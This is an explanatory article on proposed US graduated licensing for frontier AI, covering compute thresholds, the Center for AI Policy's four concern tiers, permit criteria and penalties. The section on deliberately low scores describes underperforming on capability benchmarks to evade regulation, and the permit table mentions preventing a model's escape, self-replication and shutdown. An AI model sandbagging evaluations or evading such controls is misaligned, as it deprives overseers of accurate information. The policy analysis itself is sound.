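# Proposed graduated licensing for frontier AI in US legislation

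## Licenses, tiers and the American proposals in outline

A license is government permission that a person or company needs to carry out an activity legally. Banks, airlines, drug makers and power stations in the United States all need some form of it. Since 2023, members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed licensing frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable yet built. A developer would need the government's permission to train or release such a model. Some proposals call for a graduated license, whose terms would get stricter as the model got more dangerous. A graduated license divides systems into classes called tiers, each with its own duties. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any licensing requirement for frontier models.

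Many proposals raised in discussions of AI licensing lack either a license requirement or tiers. Several have neither and would instead let an official stop a release.

### What a license changes

Suppose a company finishes training a model on Monday night and wants to sell access on Tuesday morning. Its own tests suggest that the model would give a trained biologist some help with a dangerous virus.

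If the law requires only registration, a company can open for business once it has put its name and its model on a government list, regardless of what the tests found.

The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, outlines a disclosure law. A developer would have to write and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks before it deploys a model. A developer that had kept to its plan could then sell access without an official's approval.

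Whether an independent audit requirement would delay a model's release depends on how the statute is drafted. If the statute requires only a periodic review of the company, the developer can release the model before the audit takes place. The *Frontier Act*, a 2026 House bill, provides for outside reviewers of this sort to assess "very large" developers. It requires a license for the reviewers but not for the model.

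A power to block releases is closer to licensing, and people often confuse the two. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill from Mitt Romney of Utah and four colleagues, would require a company to run an evaluation designed by the government and submit the results with a written notice. An Under Secretary of Commerce could then open a review, finish it within 90 days and prohibit the release. The bill bans only models that the Under Secretary has prohibited, so a model that is never reviewed stays lawful. Senator Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called this a "presumption of approval". It is unclear whether a company could start selling a model on the day it files its notice, because the bill sets a time limit for the review but no express waiting period for the company,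 and leaves timelines to later regulation.

Under a licensing requirement, a company cannot sell its model until the agency approves its application, even if that takes six months. If the license also covers training, the company needs permission before the training run begins, and a model trained without it is the product of an offense. Legal writers call the general approach approval regulation. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) describes it as a licensing and certification framework that clears a product for development.

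Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it, whereas under a power to block, the developer can release it unless the government intervenes. Some proposals do not fit neatly into either category. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would forbid deployment by any developer that does not take part in federal testing, but it sets no score that the model must reach. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would make federal evaluation compulsory, but the Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not stop a release and that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed its deadline.

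The government can also impose something like a license without a statute. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the phrase "de facto" licensing to describe what happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

### What a statute can grade

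The most familiar approach is to grade AI systems by class. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed four "concern levels", from low to extremely high, each with different duties.

A statute can also set different requirements for each stage of a model's development. Developers of a frontier model order specialized chips, train the model for months, and store the result as a file of learned parameters (its weights) before offering the model to customers. Possession of the weights matters even before release, because a thief who copies the file has the model. Romney's bill has a single class of model but imposes duties at several stages. Besides requiring a review before release, it would make chip sellers and cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers, owners of very large data centers report the centers' locations, and developers meet cybersecurity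 standards.

The remaining choice is how broadly a model is released. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball lists several modes: publishing the weights, publishing the weights with code and training data, providing access through the developer's own servers, and distributing the model on users' devices. The differences matter legally because some releases can be reversed and others can't. A company that hosts its model can cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A license could therefore permit hosted access to a model but refuse the release of its weights.

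A scheme's tiers may differ sharply on one of these scales and little or not at all on the others, so readers learn little from a summary that calls the scheme "tiered" without naming the scale.

### The 2023 case for licensing

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged senators to adopt licensing. Later that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how it might work. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, with a note that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

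One argument for licensing starts from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If the resulting harms are large enough, fines come too late, so proponents want a rule that applies before harm occurs.

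Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards and reporting duties first. They treated licensing as the strictest of several ways to enforce the standards, after voluntary certification and penalties from a supervisory authority. A deployment license would work roughly like drug approval, in that the developer would have to show that the model meets the standards to get the license and keep it. They thought this might not be enough, because a model can leak before release or be used heavily inside the company without ever being sold. So they also considered a license for development, with conditions such as security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Their precedents were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and the federal program that requires laboratories holding certain pathogens to register and accept inspections.

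The standards themselves contained a ladder:

- A model with no assessed severe risk would face no extra restriction.
- One with no discovered severe risk but real uncertainty would face limits on who could receive its weights, and a period of close monitoring, perhaps 12 months.
- One with some severe risks and some safe uses could go out behind safeguards such as identity checks on customers and limits on further training. The example was an assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them.
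- One whose severe risks the developer could not confidently reduce would stay undeployed, and the developer should consider deleting it.

A deployment license based on these tiers is a graduated license, and its terms depend on how widely the model is released as well as how dangerous it is.

The paper argued that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other tools looked inadequate. It cautioned that licensing the systems of 2023 would be excessive. It also warned that early rules could lock in immature tests, that compliance costs could slow innovation, including safety research, and that companies might move abroad. Licensing could concentrate power in the firms that held licenses, and the authority to refuse a license could serve narrow political interests or an authoritarian government. Another risk was regulatory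 capture, in which the regulator comes to depend on the industry for its knowledge and ends up serving it. That warning deserves more weight than a routine caveat because many of the paper's authors worked for companies likely to hold licenses.

Much of the later disagreement is over whether the two conditions in that first concession have been met, namely that there is evidence of large-scale harm and that weaker rules have failed.

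### Training compute as a first filter

Under a licensing rule for training, developers need to know before training starts whether they need a license. The finished model's abilities cannot be measured at that point, so drafters have used training compute instead. Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a compute threshold is an amount above which a legal duty applies. A common estimate for current language models is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). By that estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 FLOP.

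Anderljung and colleagues offered that figure as an example, and both Senate bills above adopted it. At 2023 prices, reaching it meant spending close to $100 million or more on computing alone, so universities and small firms fell well below it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called training compute the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

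A compute threshold does not measure danger. As algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, models below the threshold gradually become able to do what once required a model above it. Training runs have also grown fast, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Raising it would reduce that number but exempt more capable models, while lowering it would do the opposite. A further loophole is that someone can take an openly published model from just below the threshold and train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models improve, and minimal conditions on publishing models within one or two powers of ten of the threshold.

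Ball's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, accepts compute thresholds for a temporary purpose, such as getting the largest developers to talk to the government, but rejects them for rules that impose real costs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them as the best available way to spare small developers. These positions differ less than they appear to if the threshold only selects models for examination and the examination decides what follows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) takes roughly that view and adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

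### Frameworks, drafts and bills

The proposals also differ in how close they came to being law. In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a legislative framework, a statement of principles that Congress cannot enact as it stands. According to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, the framework called for a licensing regime under an independent body but described the duty as being "required to register". Bill text would have had to settle whether developers needed approval or only had to register. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is also a framework, despite its name, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), which notes that it does not define "AI company".

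A model bill is a private group's proposal in full statutory language, and it has no standing until a member of Congress introduces it. The Center for AI Policy announced one in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Baker Botts describes another, Anthropic's draft, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The advocacy group ControlAI has proposed a "three-tiered licensing system" in a policy brief, which is a step further from legislation than a model bill.

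A discussion draft is text that legislators circulate for comment before introducing it. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block AI model releases. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had published no text, and that the bill's reported terms came from aides and other people close to the talks.

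An introduced bill has a sponsor, a number and usually a committee. If it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, it lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it and start over. This happened to Romney's bill, which began as a framework. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator Angus King's office, announced the framework on April 16, 2024, and *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, invited comments until May 17. The bill followed on December 19 and replaced the framework's license with a power to block. That Congress ended about two weeks later, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as "now defunct".

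The bills of 2025 and 2026 face the same deadline in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the Frontier Act and may proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists.

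| Date | Authors and proposal | Form | License? | Tiers? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley | Framework | Yes | No | Not introduced |
| Apr 2024 | Center for AI Policy, Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act | Model bill | Yes ("permit") | Four concern levels | Not introduced |
| Apr 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King | Framework | Yes, for release | By breadth of release | Followed by S. 5616 |
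| Dec 2024 | Romney and four others, S. 5616 | Introduced bill | No; power to block | No | Lapsed January 2025 |
| By May 2025 | ControlAI | Policy brief | Yes | Three | Not introduced |
| Sept 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Introduced bill | No; compulsory testing | No | Not enacted |
| Mid-2026 | Obernolte and Trahan, Frontier Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced bill | For auditors only | By size of developer | Under revision |
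| Sept 2026 | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Unpublished draft | No; power to block | Not public | In negotiation when reported |
| Sept 2026 | Sanders and Casar, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced bill | No; ban and pause | Separate ban on superintelligence | Not enacted |
| Oct 2026 | Jayapal, National AI Charter Act | Framework | Yes ("charter") | By company value and system risk | Not introduced |
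| By Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Model bill | No; block through a federal judge | No | Shared with members of Congress |

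## How systems would be sorted into tiers

Of these proposals, the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has the most complete sorting rule. It sorts systems by training compute at first, then by test scores once there is a model to test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the bill's tier definitions in *RTFB*, his section-by-section review.

### The four concern levels

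The bill would create an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to run the scheme.

A low-concern system (Tier 1) has no capability that is likely to pose a major security risk. Because nobody can establish this for every model on the market, the bill initially classifies a system as low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. The developer of a low-concern system has no duties under the tier rules.

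A medium-concern system (Tier 2) has a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose such a risk. The bill's example is a system that turns out somewhat more powerful or harder to control than its developer expected, and so speeds up work on bioweapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous agents. Every system at or above 10^24 FLOP is placed in Tier 2 by default unless it qualifies for a higher tier.

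A system would fall into the high-concern level (Tier 3) if it already had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if its capabilities were "at or very near the frontier of AI development", where the drafters think the threats are important and not yet fully understood. The definition that Mowshowitz quotes contains no FLOP figure. The developer of a Tier 3 system would need permits for its hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment.

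The extremely-high-concern level has no definition yet. The agency would have 12 months after enactment to write one and 30 months to set the conditions for deploying such a system, so a system could be in the top tier for up to 18 months before the agency settled its deployment rules. The bill lists what the agency should consider: whether the architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there is a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned (meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend), and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, to replicate on its own, or to speed up science and engineering enough to endanger national security. Mowshowitz expected nearly every system that belonged in this tier to fail on all five counts, which would make the tier a ban in practice. He accepted a ban at some level of danger, but complained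 that without even a provisional definition the cutoff could end up far too high or far too low.

### From a training plan to a halt

Anyone training a medium-concern system would have to register a plan first. The plan would name the people responsible, the location (including any cloud service), the most compute they would use and the purpose of the system. It would also give the final scores they expect on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) chosen by an agency official.

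The developer then tests the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any one of the benchmarks listed in the bill's definitions, even if it fails the others, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must report the result and stop training.

Monthly testing is infrequent relative to how fast large companies can train models. A company with enough chips to perform 2×10^25 operations in 90 days would add almost 7×10^24 FLOP to a model between tests, nearly seven times the amount that puts a model in Tier 2. The same company could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in four and a half days, before the first monthly test came due.

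Forecasting benchmark scores before training begins has some use, though Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for them. A developer that predicts 70% and gets 40% has either misjudged its own methods or tested the model badly, and the agency would want to know which. The bill also counts a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" in an applicant's favor when it later seeks a permit, which gives developers a reason to forecast honestly.

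### Narrow systems, existing systems and the yearly review

Developers of single-purpose systems could use a fast track, with an application form of less than two pages. The bill's examples are self-driving cars, navigation, product recommendations, fraud detection, mineral prospecting, weather and economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz agreed with the earlier examples but was less sure about the later ones, since he thought an image generator could do real damage. He thought the underlying system's capabilities mattered more than the developer's stated use.

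The bill has a grandfather clause for systems that already exist when the law passes. The protection probably would not last through repeated upgrades, because the permit rules treat each substantial change to a model as something new.

By September 1 of each year, the head of the agency would have to review the thresholds for high concern and fix any that had become inadequate. Mowshowitz noted that this duty covers only thresholds that are not strict enough. He wanted the agency head to also check whether each threshold was still necessary and remove any that no longer made sense.

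### The Gladstone plan

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a much longer companion to the model bill, is an action plan for advanced AI written on behalf of Gladstone AI, a company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, the State Department commissioned the work, which began in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. The plan carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the department or the US government, so it was never an official proposal, though press coverage of a "State Department report" could easily suggest otherwise.

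Claims Journal (2024) describes four steps. The government would first impose interim safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. It would use the time gained to build basic oversight and expertise, then establish a domestic legal regime under a new regulatory agency, and finally extend that regime to other countries. The plan set numerical thresholds, which Harris later discussed with readers online.

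*Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy's web page presenting its model bill, matches the bill to "Line of Effort 4" of Gladstone's plan. The Center praises Gladstone's consultations but does not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the 284-page report. The bill supplies statutory text for one part of the plan, so an objection to another part is not automatically an objection to the bill.

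### Four systems, classified

The compute figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok-3 are outside estimates. The weather model is hypothetical, but its compute figure is plausible for a system of its kind.

| System | Training compute | Tier from compute alone | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 10^22 FLOP | Low | Very little |
| Small language model | 5×10^23 FLOP | Low | A dangerous capability, if someone finds it |
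| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 FLOP | At least medium | Test scores, nearness to the frontier, the grandfather clause |
| Grok-3 | 4.6×10^26 FLOP | At least medium | Test scores, nearness to the frontier |

The weather model is a hundred times below the compute threshold, so its owner would file nothing. The fast track would not apply, because it only speeds up permits, which begin at Tier 3. A much larger weather model, at 2×10^24 FLOP, would be medium-concern by the compute default. Its owner would have to register a training plan and run monthly tests, even though nobody expects the model to help with a cyberattack.

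A run of 5×10^23 FLOP could produce, for example, a language model with about 8 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model would start as low-concern. If it gave real help with a pathogen, it would meet the high-concern definition as written, which has no minimum amount of compute. But the duty to test starts at 10^24 FLOP, so unless the developer or an outsider checks the model anyway, nobody will have evidence to justify moving it up.

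GPT-4 used about 20 times the threshold amount, which makes it at least medium-concern. When the Center announced the bill in April 2024, GPT-4 was still close to the best system available, so the frontier clause would have made it high-concern regardless of its test scores. But because it was already on the market, the grandfather clause would presumably have applied. By late 2026, newer systems were so much better that the frontier clause would no longer cover GPT-4, and its tier would depend on its capabilities and test scores.

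Grok-3 used about 460 times the threshold amount of training compute. If Congress had passed the bill in 2024, xAI would have had to register a plan before training and could not have relied on the grandfather clause. xAI would probably also have had to stop training early. If a model with GPT-4's abilities scores 80% on one of the listed benchmarks, and xAI's methods were no more efficient than those behind GPT-4, Grok-3 would have reached that level after about 4% of its training compute.

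ControlAI's brief would require a license to train any model above 10^25 FLOP, based on compute alone. GPT-4 and Grok-3 would both need one, and the two smaller systems would not. Developers would know before buying any chips whether they needed a license, but a large, harmless model would need the same license as a large, dangerous one.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year as algorithms and data improve. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 3.3×10^23 after one year, 1.1×10^23 after two and 3.7×10^22 after three. The law's treatment of the small model in the table would soon be out of date, because in under eight months a run of 5×10^23 FLOP would reach the ability that took 10^24 at the start.

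If a model starts above the Tier 2 threshold, the number of years until an equally able model falls below it is the logarithm of the first model's ratio to the threshold, divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, started at 20 times the threshold. If the improvement is threefold a year, this takes log 20 / log 3, or 2.7 years, so a developer could have matched GPT-4 by the end of 2025 without reaching Tier 2.

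The rate is uncertain and need not be the same for every ability, and the result is sensitive to it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after three years for an ability that now takes 10^24 | GPT-4's ability falls below 10^24 after | Grok-3's ability falls below 10^24 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3×10^23 | 4.3 years | 8.8 years |
| Threefold | 3.7×10^22 | 2.7 years | 5.6 years |
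| Fivefold | 8×10^21 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |

Even the slowest of these rates brings GPT-4's abilities under the line within five years, which is not long for a federal statute.

As training gets cheaper, more inexpensive models will reach a fixed score, such as 80%, on the same benchmark, so more of them would fall into Tier 3 unless the list is revised. That is the right outcome if the benchmark measures a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. If it measures general knowledge, the agency would end up requiring permits for ordinary products.

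Section 6 of the bill would let the agency change the technical definitions, including their numerical thresholds, by regulation, partly to keep up with gains in algorithmic efficiency. This flexibility is useful because, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, passing legislation is generally harder and more resource-intensive than making agency rules. A threshold that only Congress can change will therefore tend to stay the same. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* adds that updating mechanisms get left out unless somebody champions them. It gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, whose final draft omitted most of the updating. LawAI also expects thresholds to cover models that have become harmless and to miss efficient models that are not harmless.

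Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the model bill creates a "one-way ratchet" in which the head of the agency could update rules but would find it difficult to loosen them. The text that Mowshowitz quotes partly supports him. If the agency tightened a definition, a court could weaken the new rule only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

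Congress would also have trouble blocking changes to the thresholds. Normally, once Congress has struck down a regulation, the agency may not issue one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a rule would count as new if it changed one material threshold by 20%. If Congress rejected a cut to 10^23 FLOP, the agency could issue a new rule setting the threshold at 8×10^22. Mowshowitz defended much of the bill but called this clause "shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

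### Is 10^24 too low?

Mowshowitz said more than once that the model bill's threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too low, and other laws suggest he had a point. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* lists the thresholds in current law: 10^26 FLOP in California's frontier AI law, 10^26 plus a compute cost above $100 million in New York's RAISE Act, and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. The model bill's threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of the two states'. At 2023 prices, 10^26 FLOP cost close to $100 million, so 10^24 would have cost about $1 million, which many firms not trying to reach the frontier could afford.

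A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *On the Gladstone Report* argued that the first compute threshold has to be lower than today's algorithms would justify, because algorithms will improve and regulators will probably never lower a threshold once they have set it. The commenter accepted that such a threshold might have to exclude GPT-4 and would strike many people as ridiculous. Even so, the commenter expected rules based on compute to be ineffective in the medium term.

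That argument is weaker for this bill than for most because it depends on thresholds never coming down. Under this bill, the agency could lower a threshold by regulation at any time but would struggle to raise one. Setting the initial threshold too high would therefore be safer than setting it too low.

The better defense of the 10^24 threshold is that crossing it brings few obligations. A medium-concern developer files a plan and runs tests, and nobody can refuse it permission until a score reaches 80%. Whether this is a light burden for a firm that has spent $1 million on training depends on how much the monthly tests cost. In its later redraft, the Center for AI Policy (2025) narrowed the scope considerably by exempting developers who spend less than $1 billion on training.

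### Small models with large abilities

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue that FLOP thresholds will always catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Their clearest example is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one and gets much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. They also point to efficient designs such as the mixture of experts, which sends each input through only part of the network, and Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard designs after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

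Distillation is a particular problem for the model bill because the default counts compute "during its final training run". A company could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model and distill it into a small one with 5×10^23 FLOP, and the small one would start as low-concern. The large model would have faced the full rules, so the loophole is less useful to that company than to one that distills somebody else's model. New York's lawmakers dealt with this by covering models distilled from any model that meets their compute and cost tests.

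European law has a more general remedy. Its compute threshold creates a presumption that a developer may try to rebut, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities present systemic risks. The American bill's high-concern definition could in principle cover such models too, since it sets no minimum amount of compute, but the bill doesn't require anyone to look for them below 10^24 FLOP. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has asked for several kinds of threshold, including compute, any one of which would be enough to bring a system under scrutiny. The model bill applies its tests in sequence, so a model below the compute threshold is never tested against the benchmarks.

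### Narrow systems with broad abilities

Critics attacked the treatment of specialized systems from both sides. Chilson wrote that the bill would govern AI "from weather forecasting to weapons". Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, called that deeply misleading in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024), saying that the bill explicitly exempts weather models and aims its oversight at the most advanced and potentially dangerous systems. He was right about the aim. If he meant the fast track, though, "exempts" is an overstatement, because the fast track still requires a two-page permit application. In practice, almost any weather model would face no requirements because of its size.

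Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's invitation and mostly liked it, thought the narrow-system provisions were too lenient and saw "a potentially huge hole" in them. A developer might train a powerful system for one task that also develops broad abilities. He gave the example of a model of supply and demand. The best way to predict prices may be to forecast events around the world, and a system that can do this is no longer narrow in any sense that matters for safety. Mowshowitz had considered the same loophole and doubted that it would get a developer much of a discount.

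Biology is the harder case because a narrow system can be dangerous without having broad abilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded, set a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a separate one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies also has a lower threshold for such models. A model trained on viral genomes with 5×10^23 FLOP would have been at five times the order's biological threshold, but under the model bill's default it starts as low-concern, the same as a chatbot of equal size.

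### Deliberately low scores

If a benchmark score of 80% halts a training run, a developer that has spent millions on the run has a reason to score just under 80%. The bill makes it a misdemeanor to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to get less regulatory scrutiny, punishable by six months to a year in jail plus fines. Mowshowitz thought this far too mild and wanted the offense to be a felony, because he considered it at least as bad as lying on an application.

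The word "intentionally" matters more than the punishment. A benchmark score depends on how hard the tester tries: how they phrase the questions, whether they let the model use tools, and how many attempts they give it. A company could run each test once with the simplest setup and record 74% without doing anything a prosecutor could call sabotage. The registered forecast offers some protection, because a result far below it would look suspicious, but the same company writes the forecast. An agency that ran the tests itself, or at least set the conditions for them, would depend much less on the developer's good faith.

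### What compute does better

None of these objections shows that a statute could do without compute. A capability test can only be run on a trained model, and the law would still need a simple way to decide which models must take it. Otherwise, every student project would face the same tests as Grok-3. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn partly concede this. They object to using FLOP to draw the line, but they want clear lines and think a qualitative test with several parts would create enough uncertainty to discourage innovation.

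They also worry that a company might stop training just short of the threshold to avoid regulation, and sell a worse model that is more prone to errors and bias. How likely this is depends on what crossing the threshold requires. The model bill requires a form and a monthly test at 10^24 FLOP, and few companies would cripple a product to avoid that. Companies would have a real incentive to stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in ControlAI's scheme, where they would need a license that the regulator can refuse.

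Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would not sort models at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The rules would then cover everything a large company makes, including distilled models, and nobody would need to count the operations in a model's final training run. A small company that distilled the same model could be exempt, however dangerous the model was.

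## What a permit would require and who would decide

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, a planned AI system that would be among the most capable in the world counts as high-concern for that reason alone. The company planning it would need four separate permits.

### Four permits for one model

The table follows Mowshowitz's account of the criteria.

| Permit | What the agency would score | When the company must apply again |
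|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Identity checks and controls on customers; cybersecurity; protection against physical theft | It substantially changes or adds to that set of hardware |
| Training | The greatest abilities intended and why they would be safe; a theory of how abilities will develop; a plan for surprises, up to a full halt and notice to the government; a compute limit and schedule; protection against the model's escape; detection of intruders | It wants to add features that the original permit did not include |
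| Weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities; protection against theft; access for permit holders only; the danger of the weights themselves | It wants to hold a different set of weights |
| Deployment | Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned"; traceability; limits on use in countries without adequate AI safety law; control over later modifications; a plan to monitor the system and shut it down; the chance that it could advance AI or survive and replicate on its own; direct dangers such as bioweapons and hacking | It substantially changes the model or its set of users |

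Licensing by stage has precedents. The builder of a nuclear reactor needs a permit to construct it and a license to run it, and the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers both as models for AI.

The bill lets the agency set the thresholds for approval, and the agency would update its criteria at least once a year. A company could obtain permits for hardware, training and weights, spend several hundred million dollars, and then fail to get a deployment permit because of a standard that didn't exist when it ordered the chips.

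The agency would also score the applicant, considering its plans for insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. The agency could demand outside audits, penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in), limits on computing use, watermarks and liability insurance. If it did not require a precaution on the bill's list, it would have to explain why.

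Mowshowitz welcomed the insurance provision and thought the criteria were a great start, but he distrusted the scoring and wanted more of the criteria to be firm requirements. His concern was reasonable, because if the agency adds the scores together, a company can make up for weak protection against theft of its model weights with an excellent training schedule, even though the schedule does nothing to prevent theft. A minimum score on each criterion would close that gap and give applicants a clearer idea of where they stand.

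### What counts as a change

The bill does not make clear what a "feature" is. Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini chatbot to interpret the clause. Gemini's answer was that a customized version of a chatbot would count as a new feature even if the underlying model stayed the same, and that a button for clearing the chat history might count too. Making the model faster or more efficient would not count under Gemini's interpretation, though that matters more for safety. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence of how a court would rule, but the company's lawyers would also have difficulty interpreting the clause.

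The deployment permit is similarly unclear about when adding users requires a new application. A company permitted to serve 500 research laboratories would clearly have to apply again before opening the model to the public, but whether it must do so when it signs up its 600th laboratory depends on what "substantially" means. Mowshowitz suggested that the agency offer both broad and narrow permits, with looser standards for a limited release, such as one only to researchers.

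Small changes might go through the fast track. The bill does not set the application fees, but it provides exemptions for research, fast-track and open-source applicants.

### A randomly chosen panel

The head of the agency, the Administrator, would appoint human officials called AI Judges. Three judges, chosen at random, would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges would have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or request revisions. The bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this deadline.

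The company could probably file for hardware, training and weights together, but it could not file for deployment until it had a final version of the model. If each panel took the full 60 days, the reviews would add 120 days to the project, 60 before training and 60 after. Filing one application at a time would add 240 days. A company that substantially changed its model four times a year would have a deployment application pending for 240 days each year.

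If the panel refused a permit, the company could appeal to a board with fixed members, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. He argued that criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst error is convicting an innocent person, whereas this process gives companies extra chances even though the worst error is approving a dangerous model. Jules Robins, the other reader in his review, saw some balance in a provision that gives a second official at the agency legal standing to challenge an Administrator who is not cautious enough.

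A commenter on LessWrong wanted experts to decide permits on technical grounds and judges to step in only to keep the process fair. The bill comes fairly close to that if the panels defer to their evaluators on technical matters. If they don't, the result may depend on which three officials the company is assigned, and a company that resubmits after a refusal may be assigned three others.

### Liability, crimes and emergency powers

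A permit would not protect its holder from lawsuits. The bill gives developers a duty of care and lets private parties and the government sue. Liability would be strict, so plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, with an exception for bona fide errors. If several parties were responsible, each could owe the full damages, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not defend itself on the grounds that it had published the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment. Mowshowitz supports liability in principle but thought these terms were about as severe as they could sensibly be.

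Felonies would carry 10 to 25 years in prison. They would include defying an emergency order, training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and fraudulently promising safety precautions. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in jail. A company that expects a refusal therefore risks less by never applying, an incentive Mowshowitz disliked. Setting the same penalty for knowingly training without a permit, whether or not the company had applied, would remove that incentive.

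The bill would also set up a registry of high-performance AI chips. According to Chilson's article in Reason, anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the right form would commit a crime.

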